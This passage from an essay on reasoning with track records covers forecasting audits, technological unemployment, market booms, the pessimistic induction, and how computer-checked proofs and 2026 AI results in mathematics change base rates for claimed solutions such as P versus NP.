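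The reply also rejects Luu's suggestion that anything short of "true" is false. If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, she was wrong in a very different way from someone whose event never happened. How strictly to score past predictions depends on the new claim. An investor who must repay a loan in 2030 needs to know how often forecasters got the date right. A government deciding whether to prepare at all can count a prediction as correct even if the event came a year late.

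Luu thinks accurate forecasters have detailed knowledge of their subject, whereas most futurists apply one or two big ideas to everything. He cites Bill Gates and other Microsoft managers, who foresaw in 1990s memos how the web browser would become a platform for other software. But Luu admits that he picked his successful forecasters from memory because they had done well, so his examples can't show how often experts succeed. He also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft with equally good information but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

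These audits use such different rules that nobody should combine them into a single success rate. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of forecasts in their field at 76 percent or better, more than twice Mullins's figure for technology. Still, going by most of the audits, "technology forecasts never come true" is a poor reason to dismiss a new one. If a forecast starts with a 35 percent chance of coming true and then passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 3, its chance rises to about 62 percent.

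### The fear of lasting unemployment

An audit of a mixed list can't show whether one particular argument keeps failing. For about 250 years people have worried that machines will leave large numbers of workers with nothing to do. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces what economists and workers said about it. Sir James Steuart argued in 1767 that machines would cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only for a time. But in 1772 Thomas Mortimer wished never to see machines such as saw mills, because he thought they would shut thousands of people out of useful work.

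Listing David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, among the failed prophets of permanent unemployment overstates his prediction. He had believed that machinery was good for everyone, but announced in 1821 that he had changed his mind. He now thought that money spent on machines came out of the fund that paid wages, so new machines could reduce employment. Yet he considered this a rather special case, and expected higher productivity to increase the demand for labour in the long run.

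The Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816, also had more varied aims than they are known for. In Nottingham they were mostly angry about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire were clearly determined to slow mechanisation.

The general fear proved wrong, and Mokyr and colleagues explain why. Early nineteenth-century machines could do only a limited number of human tasks. They also increased the demand for related work, such as repairing them, supervising the new factories and keeping the accounts of much larger businesses. In 1896 the economist Arthur Hadley observed that employment had grown conspicuously in the industries where machinery had improved most. A likely reason is that cheaper goods sold in much larger quantities. Most importantly, inventors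 created new products that needed whole new industries, where the children of displaced weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators.

Economists at the time largely missed this last effect because they couldn't name jobs that did not exist yet. As with Fox's figures, someone relying on past experience could allow for new jobs without knowing what they would be. But that experience is useful only as long as people still fill the new jobs.

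Weavers who expected machines to destroy their living were right, even though machines didn't cause mass unemployment. After 1815, factories quite rapidly wiped out the trades of the handloom weavers and frame knitters who worked at home. Their incomes fell while factory wages rose, and the transition took about a generation. Workers in general gained slowly too, and by one estimate British wages rose less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. Anyone who cites the Luddites to reassure workers today should say whether he means employment in general or their own jobs.

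The fear returned during the Great Depression, when there seemed to be good direct evidence for it. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague predicted that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy could find them new work. Another government economist, Edna Lonigan, replied in 1939 that the unemployment of the time had little to do with machines. High unemployment was weak evidence for Clague's view because a severe slump would have produced it anyway. For the same reason, it is hard to identify AI's effects on the labour market when interest rates or trade are also changing.

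Much the same mechanism kept the fear from coming true each time, so these episodes should not be counted as many separate failures. For a new technology, the question is whether that mechanism still works. The evidence by 2025 was mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. However, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared.

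Both findings can be true, since the weavers also lost their work while total employment held up. Neither finding contradicts the historical record on lasting mass unemployment, but neither confirms that the mechanism will keep working, because three years is too short for many new industries to appear. The most relevant evidence would be whether people or AI systems do the new tasks that AI creates. If companies give those tasks to AI systems too, the usual source of new jobs will be weaker.

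### Booms that were supposed to be different

*This Time Is Different* (2009), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, takes its title from the exception claim as it is made in finance. The book collects data on eight centuries of debt defaults, banking crises and other financial disasters. Reinhart and Rogoff write that before crises, people have repeatedly believed that disasters happen to others, in other places and at other times, and that they themselves have learned from past mistakes and the old rules of valuation no longer apply. Before 2008, for example, many Americans thought that their sophisticated financial system made it safe for the country to borrow so much from abroad.

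The book gives good reasons to distrust that belief. But neither quotations from before crises nor a collection of foolish predictions can provide a base rate. A researcher would have to start from the booms rather than the crises to get one.

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied booms in American industries from 1926 to 2014 in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. The study defined a boom by past returns alone, regardless of how it ended. An industry's shares had to have returned at least 100 percent in two years, both in total and relative to the market, and at least 50 percent over five years. The five-year condition excluded industries that were merely recovering from a collapse. A crash meant a fall of at least 40 percent within the next two years.

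Of the 40 industry booms in the study, 21 crashed and 19 did not. The probability of a crash rose with the size of the boom, from about 20 percent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to about 80 percent for those that had beaten it by 150. Yet Fama was partly right, because returns after a boom were not unusually low on average. Industries that escaped a crash often kept rising, so an investor who sold every time an industry doubled would have avoided many crashes but missed large gains.

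The base rate of a crash was thus 53 percent, so close to even that the details of each boom mattered a great deal. In the booms that crashed, share prices tended to be more volatile and to have accelerated more sharply, and companies tended to have issued more new shares. Suppose, for illustration, that two thirds of the booms that crashed had heavy share issues and only one third of the others did. The likelihood ratio would be 2, so a boom with heavy issues would have a 69 percent chance of crashing, and one without them a 36 percent chance.

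Greenwood and his colleagues had only 40 cases. Even if all of them were independent, the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 68 percent. They weren't fully independent, since several industries boomed together in the late 1990s and crashed together afterwards. A researcher who tries many features on so few cases will also find some that fit by chance. Greenwood and his colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on industries in other countries.

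### The recessions that forecasters missed

Economists who forecast growth have usually failed to predict recessions, the opposite error from predicting disasters that don't happen. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied forecasts for 63 countries in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). Between 1992 and 2014 these countries had 153 recessions, meaning years in which the economy shrank. By April of the year before, the average forecast of private economists had predicted only five of them. Forecasters usually lowered their estimates as a recession approached, but they still missed its size by a wide margin until the year was almost over.

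A recession occurred in only a little more than one year in ten, so an economist who always predicted growth would have been right nearly 90 percent of the time. Her record would look far better than Asimov's, but she would have missed every recession, making her forecasts useless to a company that wanted to know when to save cash. Judging how useful a forecaster is therefore requires knowing how she did on the rare cases that mattered, as well as her overall success rate.

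The economists were somewhat better at foreseeing recessions than the five successes suggest, because a growth forecast is a single number that can stay above zero even when the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of a recession. But An and his colleagues also found that forecasters missed strong booms, which suggests that they revised their forecasts too slowly after both good and bad news. Official and private forecasts were almost identical, so a reader who saw growth forecast in both learned little more than from one alone.

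### Is AI investment a bubble?

Several of these records bear on the dispute over AI investment. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. Later that month Jerome Powell, the US Federal Reserve chair, said that the AI boom differed from the dot-com boom of the 1990s because the highly valued companies actually had earnings. Readers can test this exception claim by checking whether highly valued companies with earnings avoided the crash in earlier booms.

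Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, was very profitable when its shares peaked in March 2000, and it still lost more than 80 percent of its value. Cisco is only one company, and many dot-com companies had no profits at all, so earnings may well lower the risk of such a fall, but they do not remove it. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their current profits by assuming their AI chips would last longer than they really would, which spread the cost over more years. Whether he is right depends on how long the chips remain worth running, which can't be determined by counting past bubbles.

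The results in *Bubbles for Fama* suggest roughly even odds of a severe crash if a group of AI companies has doubled relative to the market in two years. At those odds, optimists have reason to be much more cautious, and people who call AI an obvious bubble are usually much too certain. Whether AI shares have risen that much depends on the dates and companies chosen, since a maker of AI chips may have doubled over a period when a large software company did not.

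The features that separated past crashes from other booms also give mixed evidence here. The largest technology companies at first paid for their data centres mainly from profits, so they had less need to sell new shares. In 2025, however, several began to borrow heavily, and a company with large debts suffers more if revenue arrives late. Much of the other money went to companies such as OpenAI, whose shares did not trade on a stock exchange. The study had no data on such companies, so its crash rate may not apply to them.

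People who think the investment will pay off are making at least two forecasts. They expect the technology to keep improving and spreading, and they expect it to earn enough, soon enough, to justify what companies have spent. The first resembles Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts, about 80 percent of which came true. The second is closer to the economic forecasts in Mullins's audit, fewer than 20 percent of which came true. Neither figure is precise enough to use directly, but the difference is a reason to judge the two forecasts separately. People who had expected shopping to move online were right, but Amazon's shares still lost more than 90 percent of their value between 1999 and 2001.

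## When past failure is a guide to the present case

Anyone who applies a base rate from past cases to a new one assumes, usually without saying so, that whatever made the old cases fail could still make this one fail. Philosophers of science have examined this assumption closely because scientists once had good reasons to accept many theories that they now consider false. Some philosophers conclude that today's theories are probably false too, an inference called the *pessimistic induction*.

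### Laudan's argument, premise by premise

The best-known version is in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, where Laudan (1981) attacked scientific realism, the view that successful theories in mature sciences are at least approximately true. Realists argue that it would be a miracle if a theory made many accurate predictions without being close to the truth. Laudan replied with a list of a dozen theories that had worked well in their day but relied on things that do not exist. The list includes the theories that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and that heat is a fluid called caloric.

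One of his strongest cases is the ether, a medium that physicists once thought filled space and carried light waves. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Tests confirmed this startling prediction, but physicists no longer believe in the ether.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out the argument in five steps:

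1. Suppose that success is a reliable test of whether a theory is true.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories were false, because they differ from today's in important ways.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable test of truth.

Realists often attack the third step by arguing that an old theory can be wrong about some things and right about whatever produced its successes. Fresnel's equations for reflected light survive in the modern theory of electromagnetism, although physicists no longer think light waves are movements of an ether. Newton's theory of gravity accounted for about 531 arcseconds per century of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which was most of it. Einstein made sure that his own theory gave Newton's law as an approximation, and it also explained the rest of the shift.

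The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that this defence is too easy. If we use today's theories to decide which parts of an old theory explain its success, we will naturally pick the ones we still believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the realist reply, which is to work out why the old theory succeeded before looking at what replaced it. Einstein could do this with Newton's theory. For theories that scientists abandoned long ago, it is harder to be sure that hindsight didn't influence the answer.

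The fourth step depends on a list of theories that was not drawn at random. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory that still looks right, one could find half a dozen that do not. Moti Mizrahi later collected 124 examples of theories and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 percent of these, had abandoned 15 percent and were debating 12 percent. These figures show how much the record depends on who chooses the examples. They don't refute Laudan, because scientists may still accept a theory only because nobody has had time to overturn it.

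### The missing base rate

Even if the premises are correct, the conclusion may not follow. In 2001 Peter Lewis pointed out that a reliable test can produce more false positives than true ones when the thing it tests for is rare. Suppose that every true theory is successful, and that only 5 percent of false theories are. Success is then a good test of truth by the usual standards. The table shows how this test would perform on 1,000 theories, depending on how many are true.

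| Share of theories that are true | True and successful | False and successful | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 121 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

The top row gives Laudan's ratio of about six successful theories that were false to one that was true. His list might therefore show only that true theories used to be rare. If half of today's theories are true, a successful one is very likely to be true, even though success is no better a test of truth than it was before.

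Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, make the same objection to the realists. A theory's success makes it more likely to be true, but how likely depends on what proportion of candidate theories are true, which nobody knows. That proportion would be hard to find because people can't agree on how to count theories. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given how much the versions varied between people and over time.

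A random sample of past theories would not solve the problem either. Magnus and Callender compare it to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. The draws are a guide to the first urn only if both contain the same mixture, and the two sides disagree about whether past and present science contain the same mixture of true and false theories. Magnus and Callender recommend giving up arguments about science as a whole and asking about atoms or neutrinos separately, because scientists can often measure the base rates that matter in a particular case. For example, physicists looking for the W particle could use well-tested theories of other particles to estimate how often background events would look like it.

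Saatsi thinks Lewis has misread Laudan. Laudan concludes that success does not reliably indicate truth, and this could be so even if every current theory were true. Saatsi also doubts that Lewis's measure of reliability makes sense, because it depends on how many false and unsuccessful theories there are. It is unclear whether to count only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything in the journals. If journals published thousands more false theories that predicted nothing, success would become a more reliable test by Lewis's measure, even though the successful theories would be the same.

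Saatsi is probably right about what Laudan meant, but on this reading the argument is much less useful to a doubter. Someone who wants to reject a particular new theory because of the record needs a statistical argument, which Saatsi sets out separately. Its premises are that most successful theories so far have been false and that today's theories do not differ from them in any way that matters. Its conclusion is that any one of today's theories is probably false. The base-rate objection applies to this argument, and the doubter has to defend the second premise.

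The total number of failures can also mislead when the failures are unevenly spread. The philosopher Marc Lange imagined a company board with ten seats and 240 changes of membership in ten years. A new director who worked out the average would expect to last about five months. But all 240 changes might have involved a single seat, while the other nine directors stayed throughout. In the same way, a long list of abandoned theories might come mostly from a few fields. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, argues that if pessimistic arguments from past failure have any future, it is in narrower versions, such as one based on recent evidence that medical research is unreliable.

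### Would the record have been different?

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, offers a way to decide whether a record bears on a new case. He holds that good evidence for a conclusion is evidence we would not have if the conclusion were false. A thermometer is useful because it would have given a different reading if the temperature had been different. To apply the test to a record of failure, suppose that the new claim is true and ask whether the past would then have looked different. If it would have looked the same, the record is no evidence against the claim. (In the language of Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is 1.)

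A series of replaced theories fails this test. Before Johannes Kepler proposed that planets move in ellipses, astronomers had been wrong about the shape of the orbits. If Kepler was right, they would still have had the same observations and ideas, so they would still have proposed the same theories. Those theories would also have had to be wrong, because they contradicted his. The failure of those theories was therefore no reason to doubt him.

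Suppose an informant has told the police nine false stories and now offers a tenth. The nine lies are evidence that he is dishonest, which is a reason to doubt the new story. His record counts against him, unlike Kepler's, even though the nine stories would still be false if the tenth were true. Lipton explains that using this fact to defend him misapplies the test, because it holds fixed what he said. If he could be trusted now, he would probably have told the truth before, and so would have said different things.

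A defender of the pessimistic induction can try to treat scientists like the informant, arguing that their past failures share a cause, incompetence. If scientists were any good at finding true theories, the argument goes, they would have found some by now. Lipton gives two replies. The first is that scientists propose theories, test them and discard the ones that fail, so even very good scientists would produce a series of false theories before reaching a true one. A liar's false stories can't be explained this way, because he isn't trying them out in order to eliminate them. The second is that even if scientists were incompetent in the past, they now have more data, better instruments and the chance to learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

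The first reply gets weaker as the series gets longer. Suppose a competent group has a 20 percent chance of success each time it tries. It would fail three times in a row about half the time, but ten times in a row only 11 percent of the time, and 30 times in a row about once in 800. Lipton recognises the difficulty. He says "the core question" is whether people who were going to reach the truth would already have reached it, and he thinks the answer is far from clear, partly because so much of science is so recent. If even the best attempts at a problem have a tiny chance of success, even a highly competent group can fail many times in a row.

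### When a change of method breaks the inference

Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, also asks what connects past scientists to present ones. The evidence that refuted the theory of bodily humours has nothing to do with quantum theory, so it can't count against quantum theory directly. Past failures matter only if they show that people who form beliefs as we do are often wrong. Roush accepts that if they did show this, we ought to lower our confidence to match, but she argues that they don't, because scientists today use different methods.

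A track record is only one way to judge how reliable a method is. An engineer can tell that one machine is more reliable than another by looking at how they work. Roush proposes comparing methods of inquiry in a similar way, counting one as more reliable than another if it is better at catching some errors and no worse at catching the rest. For instance, comparing treated patients with a control group can reveal that the treated patients would have recovered anyway, which watching the treated patients alone can't.

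Knowledge of this kind can override even a perfect record. Roush recalls Bertrand Russell's example of a man who jumps from the top of a 60-storey building and remarks, as he passes the 40th floor, "So far, so good." What he knows about falling makes his record worthless as a guide to the next few seconds. A record of failure can also become worthless if people know that its cause has gone.

Roush thinks the methods must have improved for the theory in question, not just in general. If the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for variations in the speed of light, had used no new methods, the failure of Newton's physics would be a reason to doubt special relativity, which replaced it. She thinks this objection doesn't apply to relativity because earlier physicists had largely assumed that the speed of light varied, while Michelson and Morley measured it.

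One objection is that earlier scientists had new methods too. Ludwig Fahrbach defended current science by pointing out that the amount of scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years. By his estimate, the failed theories that pessimists cite come from the first 5 percent of all scientific work ever done, while the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years have survived. Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950 could have said the same about the theories of the previous 60 years, and someone in 1890 about the 60 years before that. He thought both would have been too optimistic.

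Roush answers that whenever people changed their method, their predecessors' failures stopped being a guide to their own prospects too. This is too hasty. If ten new methods in a row were each supposed to solve a problem and none did, the lack of a good method probably wasn't causing the failures, or else people were poor at recognising a good one. An eleventh announcement of a new method then belongs to a class with a bad record of its own. The ten earlier announcements needn't have been equally well supported, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Wray's argument would make Einstein's general theory of relativity as likely to be overthrown as the ancient theory of crystalline spheres, despite the far better evidence for relativity.

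Roush also puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, who must show that the new methods are no more reliable than the old. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but a reader who has to decide how much to believe can't wait for that proof. She can estimate how likely it is that the old causes of failure still operate and weight the record accordingly.

### What an exception claim has to show

If past failures are relevant to a new case only when both share a cause, then anyone claiming an exception has to show what caused the earlier failures and that this cause is now absent. Naming a difference is not enough, since every new case differs from the old ones in many ways. Kahneman's curriculum team had a detailed outline after a year, but an outline does not prevent the divorces and illnesses that delay projects. Arguing that today's AI companies are an exception because they have earnings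 has the same weakness, since Cisco also had earnings when its shares fell in 2000.

The requirement is hard to meet when failures have many causes, some of them unidentified. Removing one known cause leaves the others in place, and a new plan may bring new ones. The claim that a case is an exception is therefore easiest to defend when most past failures came from one well-understood cause. It is much harder to defend for a large building project, where the next delay may come from something that has never caused one before.

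The claim that a new case is an exception can also be partly right. If bad weather caused half of the past delays on a construction site, and the builders now work under a roof, they should expect fewer delays, but still some. A sensible reader lowers the base rate only by the share of past failures that the removed cause explains.

### Claimed proofs and the computer check

Claimed proofs of famous conjectures have a terrible record, and most of them fail for the same immediate reason. A proof in ordinary prose leaves out many small steps, which the reader has to supply. An author who expects a step to work may not notice that it doesn't, and a reader with the same expectation may miss the error too. Better authors and readers let fewer of these mistakes through, but they can't rule them out.

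The invariant subspace problem is a good example. It concerns a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that keeps length and angle but can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that moves the points of the space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a flat region, such as a line or plane through the origin, whose points all stay inside it when the operator moves them. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space of the standard, "separable" kind has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space.

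Mathematicians had claimed to answer this several times. In 1964 Louis de Branges announced a proof that the answer was yes, but the proof was wrong. In the 1970s Per Enflo found a counterexample for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but need not have angles. His paper was so long and difficult that it did not appear in a journal until 1987. The question stayed open for Hilbert spaces, and in 2023 Enflo posted a paper arguing that the answer there was yes. Two months later Charles Neville posted another claimed proof of the same answer. In 2024 a journal published a third, by four mathematicians in Jordan, and readers soon found basic mistakes in it.

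On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample by its AI model Claude that answers the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces in the negative. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the argument takes only five pages. If it is right, all the earlier claims to have solved the problem reached a false conclusion, including the one by Enflo, who had solved a related problem. Those failures showed that people easily make mistakes on this problem, so a reader had good reason to fear that Claude's argument contained one too.

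The computer check deals with that fear. The release included a version of the proof in Lean, the same proof-checking program that mathematicians used for the Riemann hypothesis. Writing a proof in Lean requires stating the theorem in a formal language and spelling out every inference, including those a human author would skip. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a step doesn't follow, the check fails, even if people expected that step to work.

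A check can still mislead people if the kernel has a bug, the proof relies on an extra axiom that assumes what it should prove, someone has left a gap that Lean accepts with a warning, or the formal statement differs from the problem that people care about. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) tested for all four problems. The auditors rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages. They found no gaps and only Lean's three standard axioms. They also unpacked every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. A statement about Banach spaces would also have passed the check, but it would only have repeated what Enflo had shown decades earlier.

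By Roush's standard, a computer check combined with an audit of the statement is a better method than expert reading alone. The computer check catches skipped steps that experts miss, and experts still judge whether the statement is the right one. Mathematicians knew the value of such checks before AI could write them. In 2003 the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, reported after years of work that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

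Suppose there is one correct solution for every 1,000 wrong ones. If expert readers let through one wrong solution in 50, a solution that satisfies them still has only about a 5 percent chance of being correct. If a computer check with an audited statement lets through one wrong solution in a million, a solution that passes has a 99.9 percent chance. The track record gives the same starting odds in both cases, but those odds hardly matter after the computer check.

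Anyone checking a formal proof must also confirm that its formal statement matches the original problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63 percent of them and special cases of another 27 percent. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together fewer than 5 percent of the total. That is a far better record than claimed proofs of famous problems used to have. Even so, a reader who wanted to rely on a result that week had reason to ask whether it had a Lean proof and whether anyone had checked the formal statement against the original problem.

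The case of de Branges shows that a good enough check can outweigh even a personal record of mistakes. In 1984 he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem about functions of complex numbers. Many mathematicians doubted him because of his earlier errors, including the one about invariant subspaces. By Lipton's test they were right to be cautious, since a careful author would probably have made fewer false announcements. But a group in Leningrad worked through the proof for several months and found it correct.

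### A base rate that changed in six months

A computer check helps a reader judge one proof. The 2026 results also changed how often people should expect famous problems to be solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The most in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That is an average of less than one a year, so the new rate was more than 60 times as high.

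The older base rate would have given very poor forecasts for these months. At the rate Davidson used, about one in 170 notable conjectures solved each year, a forecaster would have expected about 0.3 solutions from 100 problems in six months. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, djbinder found, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI was not just disproving false conjectures, which takes only one counterexample.

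Many experts had not expected this. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release. In it, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

Anthropic's own attempts on the Riemann hypothesis show how quickly a recent failure can go out of date. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, although it improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. Claude at first doubted even this smaller result. Anthropic suggests this may be because Claude had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models were. About three months after the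 failed attempt, Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude's help. A forecaster who had treated the August attempt as one more failure in a 167-year record would have given it far too much weight.

However, a rise in the number of solved problems doesn't necessarily make a new claim more likely to be right, because wrong claims may have become more common too. Suppose people used to announce 200 wrong solutions to famous problems and one correct one each year, so that a new claim had a 0.5 percent chance of being right. If correct solutions rise to 60 a year and wrong ones stay at 200, the chance rises to 23 percent. But AI also makes it easier to produce long, plausible and wrong proofs. If wrong solutions became 60 times as common too, the chance would still be 0.5 percent. A mathematician who receives an unchecked proof from a stranger can't tell from djbinder's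 figures whether it is now more likely to be right. She can ask for a Lean version, which is much easier to produce than it was a few years ago.

### P versus NP

P versus NP, one of the most famous problems, was still open in early December 2026. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every sudoku, however large the grid. Most experts believe no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP.

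Attempts to settle whether P equals NP have a long record of failure. By 2016 the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger had listed 116 claimed solutions, of which 61 concluded that P equals NP and 49 that it does not. Both conclusions cannot be true, so at least 49 of the claims were wrong. Experts also understand some of the reasons why serious attempts fail. Since 1975 they have identified several broad families of technique that appear unable to settle the question, however cleverly anyone uses them, including one that Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described in 2008. A new attempt has to avoid these known obstacles, which gives a definite standard for judging a claim that it is an exception.

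Herbst (2026) recounts in *167 Years, Then a Week* that in late November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of a problem computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The next night Aaronson wrote on his blog that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, disagreed in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it and stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

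The failed proofs have not made either of them doubt the conclusion. They disagree about how long a correct proof will take. The decades of human failure are weak evidence about that, because they would probably have looked much the same even if an AI system were going to find a proof next year. The Riemann hypothesis had an even longer record of failure a month before its proof appeared.

Fortnow's better argument is that there is no promising approach, which is direct evidence about the problem. But experts had also seen no way to reach some of the results that AI produced in 2026, so their failure to see an approach is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. New techniques may also lead to others. In October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers would be able to do all sorts of new things with them. The warm-up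 proof might help in this way, although solving an easier problem does not show that the obstacles to the harder one are gone.

Recent failures are the most informative. P versus NP remained unsolved over six months in which about a third of the most-discussed problems were solved, which suggests that it is harder than most of them. Suppose that half of such problems were within reach of the AI systems of 2026, that each of these had a 64 percent chance of being solved in six months, and that the other half had no chance. Overall, 32 percent would be solved, which matches the share djbinder found. A problem that remained unsolved would then have only about a 26 percent chance of being within reach, and a 17 percent chance of being solved in the next six months if the systems did not improve. The second figure would be higher if they did improve, as they had between August and November.

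These numbers give some support to both men. Even 17 percent in six months is far above the old base rate, and too high to be confident that a proof is decades away. But it also makes a proof in the next few months unlikely. Fortnow's prediction will come true only if AI systems remain unable to solve the problem for the rest of his life, however much they improve. Aaronson gave no date, so he could be right even if the proof takes several years.

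## Whether good direct evidence makes the record irrelevant

A reader who has worked through a new argument and found nothing wrong with it may see no reason to care that earlier ones failed. On this view, the earlier arguments failed because of their own mistakes, and if the new one has no mistakes, it is good however many bad ones came before it. Similarly, a restaurant's reputation helps people who have never eaten there, but a diner who has just finished a meal knows whether it was good. A track record is then only a rough guide for people who lack the time or skill to examine the argument itself.

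This idea can be stated exactly. One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, for someone who knows the first, the second no longer changes the probability. If H is the claim, E the direct evidence for it and R the track record of similar claims, then E screens off R when

P(H | E, R) = P(H | E)

Whether good direct evidence makes the record irrelevant depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose half the claims in one class are true, but only 1 percent in another. A careful reader finds no flaw in 90 percent of true claims and in 10 percent of false ones. A computer check passes 90 percent of true claims and only one false claim in a million. The table gives the probability that a new claim is true.

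| Evidence about the new claim | Class in which half are true | Class in which 1% are true |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 1% |
| A careful reader found no flaw | 90% | 8% |
| It passed the computer check | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

The track record hardly matters after the computer check, but after the careful reading it still determines whether the claim is very probably true or very probably false.

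A reader usually knows only that an argument seemed sound to her, as many unsound arguments have seemed to other readers. The case for ignoring the record treats this as equivalent to knowing that the argument is sound, which would establish its conclusion and make the record irrelevant. Similarly, a restaurant's record of making people ill still matters after a delicious meal, because nobody can taste most of the bacteria that cause food poisoning.

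Even a reader who never made mistakes would sometimes need the record, because direct evidence often leaves the question open. For example, nothing in the curriculum team's plan could have revealed the divorces and illnesses that came later. Base rates are ordinarily used to help with such gaps in the evidence. Philosophers have argued more about the other use of a record, as a reason to doubt one's own reading of the evidence.

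### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The standard example is a pilot, called Aisha in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. She is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges, calculates correctly and concludes that she does. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

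Aisha's gauges are direct evidence about the fuel, while her altitude is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is or what their evidence supports. It seems reckless for her to fly on as if nothing had changed. But the oxygen in her brain doesn't affect the fuel in her tank, and a colleague on the ground who saw the same readings could ignore the warning.

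A record of failed arguments can work in the same way. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years. Their mistake is evidence about how well mathematicians spot a certain kind of flaw, which a reader of the next proof could also miss, but it isn't evidence about how many colours a map needs.

Some philosophers think Aisha should remain confident about the fuel. Some of them say she should dismiss the warning because her calculation was in fact correct. Others say she should accept that she may well have misread the gauges, but remain confident about the fuel anyway. Sophie Horowitz objects that this second policy would let Aisha manufacture a track record. After several such flights, she could compare her conclusions with what she believed about the fuel, find that they matched every time, and decide that hypoxia never affects her.

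The philosophers who would keep Aisha confident make a serious point: a perfect reasoner who heeded such warnings would become less accurate, because each one would pull her away from a correct answer. But Aisha can't tell by introspection whether her reasoning is perfect, so advice that works only for people who make no mistakes is of little use to her, or to anyone deciding how far to trust their own reading of an argument.

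### Matching confidence to reliability

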